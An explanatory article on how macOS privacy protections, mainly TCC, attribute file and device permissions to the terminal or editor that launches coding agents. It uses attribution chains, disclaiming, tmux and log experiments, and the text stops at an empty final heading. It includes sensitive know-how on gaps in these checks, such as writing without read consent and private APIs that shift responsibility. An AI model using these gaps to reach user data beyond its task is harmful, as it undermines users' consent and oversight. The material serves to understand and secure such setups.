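# How coding agents on a Mac inherit privacy permissions from the terminal app

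## The four checks between a program and a file on a Mac

macOS, the operating system of Apple's Mac computers, restricts which apps may read a person's documents, messages, mail and photos, use the camera and microphone, or control other apps. The part of macOS that makes these decisions is Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). Most Mac users know it through its dialogs, in which an app "would like to access" the camera or the Documents folder and the user allows or refuses.

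A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands to do software work. Developers often run one in a terminal, an app for typing commands. TCC usually checks a command against the permissions of the app that started it, so the agent has whatever permissions the user gave the terminal, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose. How much personal data the agent can reach depends on the macOS version, the terminal's permissions, and other protections on the same files.

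### Processes, apps and signatures

A process is a running program, and it acts on behalf of a user account. When one process starts another, the second is called a child process and normally acts for the same user. In a coding agent session, the terminal starts a shell, which is the program that reads typed commands and runs them. The shell starts the agent, and the agent starts other commands. OpenAI mentions git (which tracks versions of source code), package managers and test runners as tools that Codex may run. If the agent runs `cat`, which prints a file's contents, on a file in the Documents folder, the process that opens the file is `cat`, at least three steps down from the terminal.

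To remember a decision about an app, macOS needs a way to recognise that app again. A Mac app is a folder, called a bundle, that holds the program and its resources. It has a bundle identifier, a short string such as `com.apple.Terminal`, but this string alone is weak evidence of the app's identity. Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support, warns in *Code Signing Identifiers Explained* that command-line tools typically have no bundle identifier, and that an identifier beginning with `com.apple.` does not show that the code is Apple's.

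The code signature is much harder to fake. *All About Code Signing* describes it as, at its most basic, a cryptographic signature over a tree of digests, short values that change if anyone alters the data behind them. The digests cover the program, the resources in its bundle and its entitlements, which are special abilities the developer declares in the signature. A signed program also has a designated requirement, a rule that later versions of the same app satisfy but another developer's imitation does not. Quinn recommends this requirement as the better way to identify code. macOS also relies on such rules for privacy decisions. In a technical note quoted by the Mac developer Michael Tsai (2022), Apple warns developers that macOS may fail to remember their choice about the microphone during an app's development. Without a stable signature, macOS can mistake each new build for a different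 program.

### Unix permissions, SIP, TCC and Seatbelt

A process that tries to read a file can meet four checks.

| Check | What it is for | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Unix permissions | Keeping one user's files from other users | The user account of the process, and the file's owner and settings |
| System Integrity Protection (SIP) | Keeping everyone, administrators included, from altering macOS itself | The location of the file and the identity of the program |
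| TCC | Keeping apps out of personal data that the user has not agreed to share | The app that answers for the process, and the kind of data |
| Seatbelt profile | Confining one process and its children to what their task needs | A list of rules that applies to that process |

Unix permissions are the oldest of the four checks. Each file has an owner, a group, and settings for who may read or write to it. Since 2005, macOS has also supported access control lists, which allow finer rules. A user's Documents folder is normally open only to that user. Any program the user starts, including a coding agent, passes this check, as does nearly anything that runs as root, the Unix administrator account.

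Apple introduced SIP in 2015, with OS X 10.11, because malicious software that obtained an administrator's password could act as root and change any part of the system. SIP makes critical system locations read-only, and Apple's *System Integrity Protection* states that the policy covers every process, whatever its privileges. SIP mostly restricts writing, so an agent that only reads will seldom run into it.

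A Seatbelt profile is an optional list of rules that the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces on a process and any processes it starts. Anthropic uses Seatbelt on macOS to sandbox the shell commands that Claude Code runs. An agent that runs without a profile faces only the other three checks.

Howard Oakley, a developer who writes about how macOS works, lists five barriers in The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and security* (2025). He counts access control lists separately and includes the App Sandbox, the confinement that Apple requires of apps in its App Store, instead of an agent's own profile. In both lists, a program must pass every check that applies.

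If an agent runs `cat` on a file that only root may read, Unix permissions block it even when the terminal has Full Disk Access, TCC's broadest permission for files. The command succeeds with `sudo`, which runs it as root once the user has authorised it. If the terminal lacks Full Disk Access, TCC blocks `sudo cat` on the database where Apple's Messages app stores conversations, even though root passes the Unix check. A process with both root and Full Disk Access still cannot rewrite a system file protected by SIP.

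Full Disk Access does not override Unix permissions, as Oakley repeated in October 2026 in *What controls access to files?*, on his site, The Eclectic Light Company. A command that an ordinary user starts in a terminal must still pass the Unix check on each file, so it normally can't open another user's Documents folder. Apple's support page *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*, from November 2026, warns that an app with this permission can "access all of the files on your Mac", including data from other user accounts. That is a fair description of a backup program that runs as root, but not of a command run by an ordinary user.

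### From address books to documents

TCC exists because Unix permissions separate users but don't separate one user's apps. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) gives the example of a note-taking app. It runs with its user's full privileges, so if Unix permissions were the only protection, it could read all the user's mail without anyone knowing.

According to *Evolution of macOS security* (2025) by the security researcher Csaba Fitzl, TCC was first released with OS X 10.8 in 2012 and covered little beyond data such as contacts. macOS 10.14 Mojave greatly extended it in 2018. The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of privacy protection on Macs* (2024) lists 15 categories of information that Mojave protected, including Mail, Messages, Safari browsing history, Time Machine backups, camera input and the automation of other apps. macOS 10.15 Catalina extended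 protection to ordinary documents in 2019, adding the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, iCloud Drive, other companies' cloud storage, and removable and network volumes. A command that could list the Documents folder freely under Mojave therefore needed consent under Catalina.

The number of categories in the settings had grown to 20 by macOS 13 in 2022, and macOS 14 extended protection to the private folders of every sandboxed app. (Apple's version numbers jump from macOS 15 in 2024 to macOS 26 in 2025.) Users cannot remove protection from a folder such as Documents or add it to a folder of their choice.

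### How TCC asks and remembers

A background process, `tccd`, handles permission requests. Apple's software frameworks call it when an app tries to use something like the camera, and the kernel's sandbox forwards requests for files to it. Each kind of protected resource has a named service: `kTCCServiceCamera` for the camera, `kTCCServiceSystemPolicyDocumentsFolder` for the Documents folder, and `kTCCServiceSystemPolicyAllFiles` for Full Disk Access. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) explains that `tccd` normally prompts the user the first time an app requests a service, and returns the stored answer after that. A grant is a stored decision that a given app may use a given resource.

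A program can gain access to a file through the user's consent or intent. Users give consent by approving a prompt. They show intent by picking a document in the File Open dialog or double-clicking it in the Finder, and no prompt follows. When an agent searches a folder on its own initiative, the user hasn't shown intent in either of these ways, so access for the agent's commands usually depends on consent.

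macOS stores the decisions in two databases, one for the whole Mac and one for each user. *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process*, by a developer of the Qt programming toolkit, puts them in `/Library/Application Support/com.apple.TCC` and the same path inside the user's home folder, though macOS 27 has moved the user's database to a protected container. Oakley recorded the split in macOS 26.4 logs for The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026). When his test app tried to list the Documents folder, the system-wide `tccd` received the request about Full Disk Access, and the user's own `tccd` received the one about Documents.

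For folders such as Documents, TCC restricts reading much more than writing. In April 2026, Oakley tested this in macOS 26.4 with an app built for the purpose, and reported in The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) that the app could write to protected folders wherever Unix permissions allowed it. He had written in The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (November 2025) that an app without access should need consent or a Save dialog to put a file there. The test is better evidence, at least for that version, and implies that an agent may be able to save a file into a folder whose contents it cannot list.

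Users review their decisions in System Settings, under Privacy & Security (before macOS 13, in System Preferences under Security & Privacy). The command-line tool `tccutil` can only remove decisions. It takes the service name without the prefix, optionally followed by a bundle identifier. For example, `tccutil reset SystemPolicyAllFiles com.apple.Terminal` should clear the Full Disk Access setting of Apple's Terminal app. Oakley collected 36 possible service names for macOS 15.3.1, few of which Apple documents. In *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, Tsai (2026) reports that the tool's manual page dates from 2012 and that resets often fail. Some of his customers have had to turn off SIP to repair the database, or even reinstall macOS.

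### Full Disk Access and Files and Folders

The Full Disk Access permission lets an app read nearly all TCC-protected data without further prompts. It does not cover devices such as the camera and microphone.

A Files and Folders permission gives an app access to one protected folder, such as Documents, or one class of volume, such as removable volumes. It is narrower than Full Disk Access. An app may read the contents of a protected folder only with the user's consent or a sign that the user intends it to.

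A Files and Folders permission usually begins with a prompt, and in macOS 26.4 an app appears in the Files and Folders list only after it has tried to read a protected location. Full Disk Access has no prompt. Tsai (2026) explains in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* that an app cannot request it through the system or check whether it already has it, and can only tell the user how to turn it on in settings. Apple says the permission exists so that backup apps can work. Tsai replies that many other kinds of app, including all but one of his own, need it to work around missing or broken interfaces.

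Turning off Full Disk Access also has a different effect from turning off Documents under Files and Folders. TCC checks for Full Disk Access first and allows the read if the app has it. Otherwise it checks for a decision on the particular folder, and prompts only if there is none. Turning off Full Disk Access therefore does not block the app by itself. Turning off Documents makes TCC block the app from that folder without asking again, unless the app has Full Disk Access. When Oakley disabled Documents for his test app and then gave it Full Disk Access, the app could still read the folder. TCC blocked it again once he removed Full Disk Access.

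The same order applies to a terminal. If a user switches off its access to Documents but leaves Full Disk Access on, an agent running there still has access to the folder. Command-line tools have no window in which to ask for consent, so TCC treats an app as responsible for their requests. For most tools run from Terminal, that app is Terminal. The Eclectic Light Company advises against leaving Full Disk Access on for Terminal longer than necessary, because every tool run in its shell receives the same access.

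## How macOS decides which app answers for a command

When a process asks for a protected resource, TCC checks the permissions granted to the responsible process, which may be a different process. TCC finds the responsible process by tracing the attribution chain, the series of processes that leads to it from the process making the request. An app opened from the Dock or the Finder is normally responsible for itself, so there is nothing to trace, but a command typed in a terminal has a longer chain.

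According to The Eclectic Light Company, a command such as `ls`, which lists a folder's contents, cannot request consent itself, so TCC goes up the chain of processes that launched the command until it reaches an app whose privacy settings it can apply.

Apple has published little about how TCC builds the chain, but more about its purpose. *TN3179* covers the permission, introduced in macOS 15, for connecting to devices on the local network. It explains that macOS looks for the "responsible code" behind a request so that the alert can show a meaningful app name, the user's choice covers the whole app instead of one helper tool, and the choice appears in System Settings. The note is weaker evidence about files because the local network permission has its own exemptions, but the same reasons would apply to them.

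### Parent, requester and responsible process

The parent of a process is the process that started it. The parent is very often also the responsible process, but macOS records the two separately. Apple's *es_process_t*, the structure macOS uses to describe a process to security software, has a separate field for each. Apple's *Defining launch environment and library constraints* explains that a developer can require a program to have a particular parent, a particular responsible process or both, and that macOS will not run the program if a requirement fails.

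In *Protect your Mac app with environment constraints*, a talk at Apple's developer conference, Kendall-Kuppe (2023) gave examples of how a process's parent can differ from the process responsible for it. An app may include an XPC service, a helper program that does part of the app's work in a separate process. `launchd`, the system process that starts background programs, starts the service and is its parent, but the app is responsible for it. If the app starts a helper directly, the app is both its parent and its responsible process. If that helper then starts a second helper, the first helper is the parent of the second, but the app is still responsible for both. A command run by a coding agent is in much the same position as the second helper, but further down the chain of processes.

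The process that sends the request to TCC may be yet another process. For protected files, the kernel's sandbox reaches `tccd` through a helper process called `sandboxd`, according to *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy*. In Oakley's macOS 26.4 logs for The Eclectic Light Company, TCC listed his test app as the accessing process and `sandboxd` as the requesting process. Although `sandboxd` runs as root, TCC based its decision on the permissions granted to the test app. Anyone checking these logs to see why TCC refused a command can therefore usually ignore the requesting process.

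The prompt normally names the app of the responsible process, and TCC stores the user's answer under that app. The prompt may not mention the program that needs the data.

### The Qt experiment

Tor Arne Vestbø demonstrated this on the Qt blog with a small test program called MyApp, which tries to open the folder where macOS keeps the user's calendars and prints whether it succeeded. He packaged it as an app with its own bundle identifier, `com.company.MyApp`.

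When he opened MyApp from the Finder, macOS asked for calendar access on behalf of MyApp and listed his answer under that name in the settings. He cleared the answer with `tccutil` and started the same, unchanged program by typing its path in iTerm, an alternative to Apple's Terminal. This time, the prompt named iTerm as the app that wanted access to his calendars.

Vestbø then looked up the responsible process with `launchctl`, a command-line tool for inspecting and controlling `launchd`:

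`sudo launchctl procinfo $(pidof MyApp) | grep responsible`

For the copy started in iTerm, the responsible path was `/Applications/iTerm.app/Contents/MacOS/iTerm2`. For a copy opened from the Finder or with the `open` command, it was MyApp's own path.

He did not give the macOS version, but he wrote between the releases of macOS 10.15 and Qt Creator 7. The experiment covers only the calendar permission. Its strengths are that it varies only the launch method and that the prompt and the `launchctl` output agree.

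### From the terminal to the agent's command

The same steps apply to a coding agent. Suppose a user opens Terminal from the Dock and starts an agent by typing its name, and the agent runs `cat` on a file.

| Process | Parent | Responsible process |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | `launchd` | Terminal |
| Shell | Terminal | Terminal |
| Agent | Shell | Terminal |
| `cat` | Agent | Terminal |

Real sessions often have more processes than this. For example, an agent may start a new shell for each command, which makes that shell the parent of `cat`, but the responsible process stays the same.

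Oakley's *How privacy protection is enforced through the Attribution Chain*, published by The Eclectic Light Company, traces a shorter chain through the logs of macOS 10.14. He ran `ls ~/Library/Calendars` in Terminal. TCC identified `ls` as the process seeking access and Terminal as the responsible app, passing over bash, the shell between them. Terminal did not have Full Disk Access, so TCC checked the narrower Calendar permission and displayed a prompt for Terminal. Other apps must supply a usage description, a sentence explaining why they request the data, before macOS shows such a prompt, but Apple's Terminal was exempt. Oakley denied access, and `ls` returned an error.

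He then quit Terminal, gave it Full Disk Access and opened it again. TCC traced the same chain from `ls` to Terminal, found the permission and allowed the request without a prompt. Oakley warns that a new entry in the Full Disk Access list takes effect only when the app next opens. If so, a user who adds the terminal to the list during an agent session will have to restart both the terminal and the agent before the agent can use the new access.

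If an agent searches the Documents folder and the terminal has no stored decision about it, macOS shows a prompt asking whether to give the terminal access. The user would see the same prompt if the request came from a test script that the agent ran or a command the user typed in another tab, and the answer covers all of them from then on.

The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, give advice that fits this rule. If file reads or folder listings hang, they tell users to give access to whatever runs the agent, such as Terminal, iTerm, an app started by `launchd`, or an SSH process. Vestbø's `launchctl` command should also work for a running agent if the user replaces `$(pidof MyApp)` with the agent's process ID.

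### A child process that used its parent's grant

To find the responsible code, macOS generally follows the chain from child process to parent, as Apple's developer support confirmed in the forum thread *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure* (Quinn, 2025). In the thread, a developer described a Swift monitoring app that started a Python program as its child. The user had given the app permission to record the screen, monitor keyboard and mouse input, and use the accessibility features, but the Python program could use none of these permissions. Quinn replied with the general rule, then ran a test on macOS 15.7.1.

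Quinn used a test app that had no entry under Input Monitoring, the permission to observe the keyboard and mouse. When the app began monitoring, macOS displayed an alert, and Quinn turned on the permission in System Settings. After a restart, the app could monitor input without an alert. Quinn then changed a setting so that the app started a child process to do the monitoring. This also worked without an alert, because macOS traced the child to its parent and found the parent's permission.

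The test extends the evidence beyond files and calendars to a permission that could expose everything a user types. However, it covered only one generation, because the app started the child process directly. Quinn also warned that a child process might do something that breaks the chain, and that in some situations macOS doesn't follow the chain as expected. The test didn't explain the developer's failure. Before looking further, Quinn asked whether the Python program was supposed to keep running after the app quit.

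### Launching with `open`, `launchd` and SSH

The simplest way to start an app outside the terminal's chain is with the `open` command. Vestbø found that an app started this way is a child of `launchd` and responsible for itself, even when the user types the command in a terminal. This works only for app bundles, not for tools such as `cat` or `git`. An app that an agent starts with `open` should therefore use its own permissions, whereas the same app started by its path uses the terminal's. This account is based on Vestbø's observation, not on a rule that Apple has set out for TCC.

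`launchd` can also run a script at login or on a schedule, with no terminal to trace back to. Apple calls such a background program a launch agent if it runs for a logged-in user and a daemon if it runs for the whole system. (The term "launch agent" is unrelated to AI agents, though `launchd` can run those too.) A developer reported in *XPC Service Installed Outside App Doesn't Set Responsible* that macOS 15.7.1 treated a launch agent as responsible for itself, even though an app had requested its services. Quinn answered that the idea of a responsible process doesn't really make sense here. The first app to connect starts the launch agent and later apps connect to the same process, so no single app requests all of its work.

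For the local network permission, Apple documents a way to connect a launch agent with an app. The developer names the app under `AssociatedBundleIdentifiers` in the agent's configuration file. For files, users have mostly had to find out by trial and error which program needs the permission. For macOS 10.14, Oakley advised trying the command-line tool first, then the script that calls it, then the shell that runs the script, and then any app that runs the script.

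In several reports, access depended on the shell's permissions. A developer in *Full Disk access to launchctl script* found that giving Full Disk Access to `zpool`, a storage tool, was not enough for a script run by `launchd`. Giving it to bash helped, but the developer thought this "an excessively large hammer". In *Reply to daemons are unable to access files or folders* (2021), another developer's program worked when started from a terminal, but when started by `launchd` it could not access anything until `/bin/sh`, the shell that ran its startup script, had Full Disk Access. The first developer's worry is reasonable, because if TCC treats the shell as responsible, any other script that `launchd` runs through that shell should get the same access.

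SSH lets a user log in to a Mac from another computer. Apple states in TN3179 that commands run over SSH, and any child processes they start, automatically have access to the local network, but the note does not cover files. In August 2020, when macOS 10.15 was current, Oakley warned on The Eclectic Light Company's *TCC* page that Remote Login, the SSH service in macOS, gave access to protected folders without the user adding any entry to the privacy settings, and that attackers were using this. macOS 26 and 27 may behave differently, but the warning suggests that an agent started over SSH may have more or less access than the same agent in a Terminal window.

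### Sessions that outlive their window

A terminal multiplexer such as tmux keeps a session running in a background process, so the user can close the window and return later. This is useful for an agent with hours of work to do, but the agent can still be running after the terminal that started it has quit. Apple does not document what TCC should do in that case.

*Tmux Ls Operation Not Permitted* (2022) describes an error that appeared soon after an update to macOS 13. In a new tmux session, `ls` failed with "Operation not permitted". The author added tmux itself to the Full Disk Access list, quit every tmux session and started a new one, after which commands worked again. Restarting tmux from a terminal that already had access might have been enough on its own, so the fix doesn't establish that tmux had become the responsible process.

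A similar problem affects the local network permission. *How local network privacy could affect you* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2026), which covers macOS 15 and 26, mentions reports that closing Terminal while its child processes are running can make them lose their exemption and break their connections. Perhaps a command can rely on the terminal's permissions only while the terminal is running. This would explain both cases, and Quinn's question about the Python program also suggests it, but none of these sources tests the idea directly. A user who leaves an agent in tmux should therefore allow for the agent losing access partway through the job, or for tmux needing its own permission.

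### Editors with a built-in terminal

Many developers run agents inside a code editor. Vestbø also checked CLion and Visual Studio Code and found that each was the responsible process for a program launched from it. An agent in an editor's built-in terminal should therefore use the editor's permissions, regardless of whether Apple's Terminal has Full Disk Access.

Reports from users of Cursor, an editor with a built-in coding agent, show that this can go wrong. In *Cursor regularly loses Documents access on Mac*, a user of version 2.1.34 found that `ls ~/Documents` failed in the editor's terminal with no prompt, although Cursor did sometimes prompt for the same folder. In *Repeated macOS TCC prompt "Allow cursor-vscode to access Xcode"*, another user reports that macOS repeatedly prompted them to let "cursor-vscode" access Xcode, Apple's development environment, and did not reliably save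 the answer. The requests came from `mcpbridge`, a program started by a Cursor helper process to connect AI tools to Xcode.

That user attributes the problem to the helper's generic bundle identifier, `com.github.Electron.helper`, which comes from Electron, the framework Cursor is built on. This is plausible because TCC needs a reliable identity to attach a decision to, but it has not been confirmed.

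Editors also differ from Apple's Terminal in how local network privacy applies to them. During the macOS 15 betas, Quinn explained in *Unclear working of Local Network Privacy feature on macOS Sequoia* that Terminal is the responsible code for a tool run from it, and that Terminal is exempt from local network privacy because it is a system app. Visual Studio Code is not a system app, so a command run in its terminal should cause a prompt. In *Local Network Privacy not Working as Documented* (2025), a developer reported seeing such prompts, but also saw them for tests run from Terminal, which contradicts Apple's technical note.

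### The macOS 11.4 change for helper tools

Apple has also changed the attribution rules in a minor update. Before macOS 11.4 (2021), a background helper inside an app's bundle could use the Full Disk Access the user had given the main app. A developer in the forum thread *Breaking changes to Full Disk Access in 11.4 Beta 3* reported that the helper lost this access after the update.

Tsai collected such reports in *macOS 11.4 Breaks Full Disk Access for Helper Tools* (2021), and the comments help narrow down the change. The developer of Find Any File, a file search app, reset the app's permissions under macOS 11.4 and gave it Full Disk Access again. Its helper, which the app starts as a child process, could still search the whole startup volume. Another developer had the same experience. The helpers that lost access seem to have been those started by `launchd` or a similar mechanism.

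One commenter linked the change to Apple's fix for a security flaw, CVE-2021-30713. As Tsai understood it, macOS had not detected when someone added a foreign helper to a trusted app, so the helper could use the app's permissions. If that is right, a helper no longer got those permissions just by being inside the app's bundle, but one that the app itself started kept its access. A coding agent in a terminal is started from the terminal app, so the update should not have affected it.

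### Disclaiming

A parent process can also deliberately start a child process as its own responsible process, which is called disclaiming. Vestbø came across disclaiming after wondering why the developers of Qt Creator, the development environment for Qt, had been adding usage descriptions for contacts, calendars and photos. He didn't expect Qt Creator to need any of these, but the programs people developed with it did. Qt Creator started those programs and was responsible for them, so macOS only took a usage description into account if it was in Qt Creator itself.

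Xcode did not have this problem, and neither did lldb, a debugger that runs in a terminal. When Vestbø launched MyApp from lldb, `launchctl` listed MyApp as its own responsible process. In lldb's open-source code, he found a call to the function `responsibility_spawnattrs_setdisclaim`. A parent process calls it to set a flag just before starting a child with `posix_spawn`, a standard way to start a process. Vestbø built a small tool that did the same, and MyApp could then get calendar access in its own name when launched from a shell. Qt Creator 7 adopted the method for the programs it launches, and its developers removed the usage descriptions.

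When a parent disclaims a child process, the child can no longer use the parent's permissions and must get its own, so a program that worked because its terminal had Full Disk Access may stop working.

The function is private, meaning Apple does not document it or promise to keep it. The code in LLVM's *PosixSpawnResponsible.h* looks for the function while lldb is running and continues without an error if it is missing. On a version of macOS without the function, lldb would still start the program, but the terminal would presumably be responsible for it again.

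Firefox's developers adopted the same call in 2019, after a problem with a helper that Adobe's Acrobat extension relies on. Firefox starts this helper, which could no longer control other apps after Mozilla turned on the Hardened Runtime, a set of restrictions that a developer adopts when signing an app. Haik Aftandilian of Mozilla, in *[macOS] Disclaim native messaging helper applications when launching*, reported that when Firefox was started from Terminal, the chain ran from the helper to Firefox and on to Terminal, but TCC stopped at Firefox and refused the request because of Firefox's entitlements. He concluded that TCC appears to work back along the chain only until it can reach a decision. TCC may therefore decide some requests, at least those for controlling other apps, based on an app between the command and the terminal.

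Aftandilian gave another reason to disclaim the helpers. If a helper caused a prompt, TCC stored the user's answer under Firefox, even though Mozilla did not control the helper. Firefox might then have the same permission without asking for it. Once Firefox disclaimed the helper, macOS no longer attributed its requests to Firefox, and the Acrobat extension worked. Mozilla's testers confirmed this on macOS 10.15.

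A terminal could disclaim everything that runs in it. In *Add an experimental flag to disclaim ownership of children of iTermServer*, Nachman added this option to iTerm2 but left it off by default to avoid adding risk to the upcoming version 3.5. With the option on, a sample program that used Bluetooth triggered a permission prompt with empty quotation marks where the app's name should be, so a user could hardly make an informed choice.

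Command-line tools can avoid at least part of this problem. In July 2025 Tsai quoted advice from the developer Peter Steinberger for tools that control other apps through AppleScript, Apple's scripting language. He recommended embedding an information file in the tool and signing the tool with suitable entitlements. The tool can also use the private call so that the prompt does not name the host app.

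Electron now lets apps built on it disclaim their helper processes. The option is off by default, but Electron's documentation recommends it for third-party or otherwise untrusted code. The agent built into Xcode 26.3 already has some kind of separate identity, since a user in *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder* received a request for Desktop access separate from Xcode's own.

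## What happens when a command opens a protected file

`cat` calls the kernel to open a file and prints what comes back. It has no code for contacting TCC, so TCC can allow or deny access only if the kernel pauses the request and contacts TCC itself. The kernel does this through its sandbox, which checks every process on the Mac, including a coding agent that runs without a Seatbelt profile.

### From the system call to the platform sandbox policy

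A program opens a file by making a system call, such as `open`, to the kernel. Mark Rowe (2024) described what happens next in two articles, *Sandboxing on macOS* and *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy*. Apple documents little of this, and Rowe worked from the sandbox policies.

The kernel has around 300 policy hooks, which are points in its code where another component can approve or refuse an operation. Programs can't skip them, which is why the framework is called the Mandatory Access Control Framework. In a post listed on Apple's *App Sandbox* forum page, Quinn counts mandatory access control as separate from both Unix permissions and the App Sandbox. The sandbox is a kernel extension that uses many of these hooks. When `cat` calls `open`, the kernel runs the matching hook early in handling the call. The sandbox translates the hook into a named operation, such as `file-read-data`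 for reading a file's contents, and looks for a rule that covers it.

macOS first checks the platform sandbox policy, Apple's sandbox rules for every process on the Mac. The policy implements part of System Integrity Protection (SIP). Its rules can depend on a program's signature and entitlements, which is how Apple's installer and updater can change files that other programs can't.

If the platform policy allows the operation, the sandbox then checks the process's own profile, if it has one. If either denies the operation, the system call normally fails with `EPERM`, and command-line tools print "Operation not permitted".

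### Rules marked "with user-approval"

An ordinary sandbox rule allows or denies an operation immediately, but TCC may have to wait for the user to decide. An `allow` rule in the platform policy can therefore include the modifier `with user-approval` and the name of a TCC service. When an operation matches such a rule, the kernel extension contacts the helper process `sandboxd`, which sends `tccd` a request for that service.

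The Eclectic Light Company's *Watching Mojave’s privacy protection at work* (2018) describes what `tccd` did next in macOS 10.14. It gathered details about the process requesting access, built the attribution chain to find the responsible process, checked that process's entitlements, made a decision and replied. Logs from macOS 26.4 show a similar sequence, with a prompt if the user has not yet decided. The reply returns through `sandboxd`, and the kernel then lets the system call proceed or makes it fail.

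macOS 27 no longer prompts the user when a program tries to open files in the private containers of another developer's apps. It denies access by default, and the user can change this only in settings. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* quotes the sentence announcing the change in Apple's release notes. Apple put the change under System Integrity Protection (SIP), which fits Rowe's account of the platform policy as part of SIP.

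### Storage classes

The platform policy recognises sensitive files partly by their storage classes, which are labels that mark whose data a file contains or which permission guards it. Rowe counted about 130 storage classes in macOS 15.1. Most refer to the data of a particular app or framework, such as Safari, FaceTime or CloudKit, and a handful have the same names as TCC services.

The policy has different ways of assigning a class:

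- `kTCCServiceSystemPolicyDownloadsFolder` covers everything inside any user's Downloads folder.
- `Safari` covers a list of folders, including Safari's caches, its containers and the `Library/Safari` folder in the user's home folder.
- `kTCCServiceSystemPolicyAppBundles` depends on whether the file system marks an item as an app bundle, so it does not name a folder at all.

A file has one storage class at a time. The kernel extension caches the class to avoid determining it for each request, and discards the cached class after events that might change it. If a user moves a bank statement from Downloads into a project folder, the file should lose the Downloads class, and an agent working on the project could then read it without permission for Downloads.

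The policy combines the storage class with the path and facts about the process to determine whether a request needs the user's approval.

Tsai quotes the developer Ron Elemans, who found that in macOS 27.3 beta 2 an Apple interface for coordinating access to files had stopped working with some databases. According to the error message, one of the extra files that a database keeps alongside its main file was "protected by a different storage class" from the main one. Elemans did not know whether this was a bug or a deliberate change.

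### The camera's two routes to TCC

For some resources, an Apple framework contacts TCC before the kernel sandbox needs to. For example, apps normally record video through AVFoundation, Apple's framework for audio and video. AVFoundation calls a private function, `TCCAccessRequest`, to check with `tccd` whether the app may use the camera.

If that were the only check, an app could avoid it by avoiding AVFoundation. The camera is a hardware device, and a determined developer could reach it through IOKit, the lower-level interface to devices. The platform policy closes this gap with a rule that begins:

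```
(allow iokit-open-user-client
  (with user-approval "kTCCServiceCamera")
```

The rest of the rule lists the FireWire, USB and built-in camera interfaces it covers, and the Apple programs and entitlements it exempts. An app that directly opens one of these devices triggers the same camera prompt, but through the kernel and `sandboxd`.

Most privacy checks on files go through the kernel, because any program can open a file without a special framework. An agent should therefore face the same check whether it reads a document with `cat`, a Python script or a program it has just written and compiled. All of them need the same system calls, which trigger the same kernel hooks.

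### Three requests in the macOS 26.4 logs

Oakley's study for The Eclectic Light Company shows the route in log entries. His test app, Insent, has no App Sandbox and no entitlements, yet `sandboxd` handled its attempt to list the Documents folder. He published log extracts for three cases: Insent had no stored decision about Documents, Insent had permission, and he had switched Insent's permission off. The times below come from those extracts and are in milliseconds after Insent tried to list the folder.

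| Event | No decision yet | Documents allowed | Documents switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sandboxd` begins its approval request | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Request about Full Disk Access | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Request about the Documents folder | 31 | 38 | 38 |
| Prompt appears | 60 | none | none |
| Sandbox logs the decision | 2,594 | 59 | 60 |
| Insent continues or reports failure | 2,604 | 61 | 60 |

TCC checked for Full Disk Access first each time, as it usually does. The result line for the Documents check contained `authValue=2` when Insent had permission and `authValue=0` when it did not.

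The extracts record one run each on a single Mac mini, so the exact times matter little. But in the first case, Insent could do nothing with the folder until Oakley answered the prompt, about two and a half seconds after it appeared. A command run by an agent should wait in the same way, possibly for hours if the user has left the Mac. This may be why OpenClaw's developers treat a file read that hangs as a sign of a missing permission.

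Oakley made these logs before the macOS 27.3 betas, which let apps request access to specific protected folders and let users grant it instead of giving Full Disk Access (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). If terminals adopt this, more of an agent's requests will depend on the check for a particular folder than do now.

### Writing without permission to read

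TCC still controls writing less strictly than reading after a user withdraws consent. In The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026), Oakley switched off Insent's access to Documents. The app could no longer list the folder's contents, but it could still write a new file there.

Ten days later, The Eclectic Light Company published tests of more locations, and in some of them TCC restricted writing too.

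| Location in macOS 26.4 | Listing and reading | Writing a new file |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, Documents, Downloads | Needs consent | No TCC control |
| iCloud Drive | Needs consent | No TCC control |
| Removable and network volumes | Needs consent | Needs consent |

On removable and network volumes, consenting to one action also allowed the other. But macOS didn't treat every external disk as removable. It didn't protect a volume on a backup drive that it mounted during startup, but it did protect an SSD that Oakley connected well after login. An agent working on an external drive may therefore cause a prompt one day and not the next, depending on when the user plugged the drive in.

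Oakley found no switch for withdrawing consent to iCloud Drive access. A user who lets a terminal list iCloud Drive for one task may have to use `tccutil` to revoke that access.

The gap for local folders makes some sense given TCC's purpose, because an app can add a file to Documents without learning what is already there. But if an agent saves a report there and then runs `ls` to check its work, the `ls` may fail.

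Oakley's tests covered only new files, so they don't show whether a program could overwrite or delete an existing document whose name it already knew. Sandbox policies can treat creating a file as a separate operation, so a rule that allows a program to create files doesn't necessarily allow it to change existing ones.

### Permissions that do restrict writing

Some TCC permissions mainly prevent changes. macOS 13 introduced `kTCCServiceSystemPolicyAppBundles`, which governs changes to installed apps. The defence company L3Harris (2025) tested it by installing an app and refusing the permission prompt that appeared. The installer seemed to continue, then stopped with an error, and the logs showed it had failed to move the app into the Applications folder.

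This protection can also interfere with legitimate updates. In the forum thread *macOS 27 beta*, a developer reported that TCC intermittently blocked writes while an installation script unpacked an app. Quinn's general advice for developers who must update apps themselves was to leave the existing bundle alone, build a new one in a private location and swap it into place. An agent that patches an installed app file by file could have the same problem, even though it can create documents freely.

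Rowe's list of storage classes also includes `kTCCServiceSystemPolicySysAdminFiles`, which covers configuration files such as `/etc/passwd`, `/etc/sudo.conf` and the system's list of scheduled jobs. Ordinary programs can read `/etc/passwd` without a prompt, so this class presumably also restricts writing. TCC therefore restricts some writing, but not in the folders where people keep most of their documents.

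### What metadata may reveal

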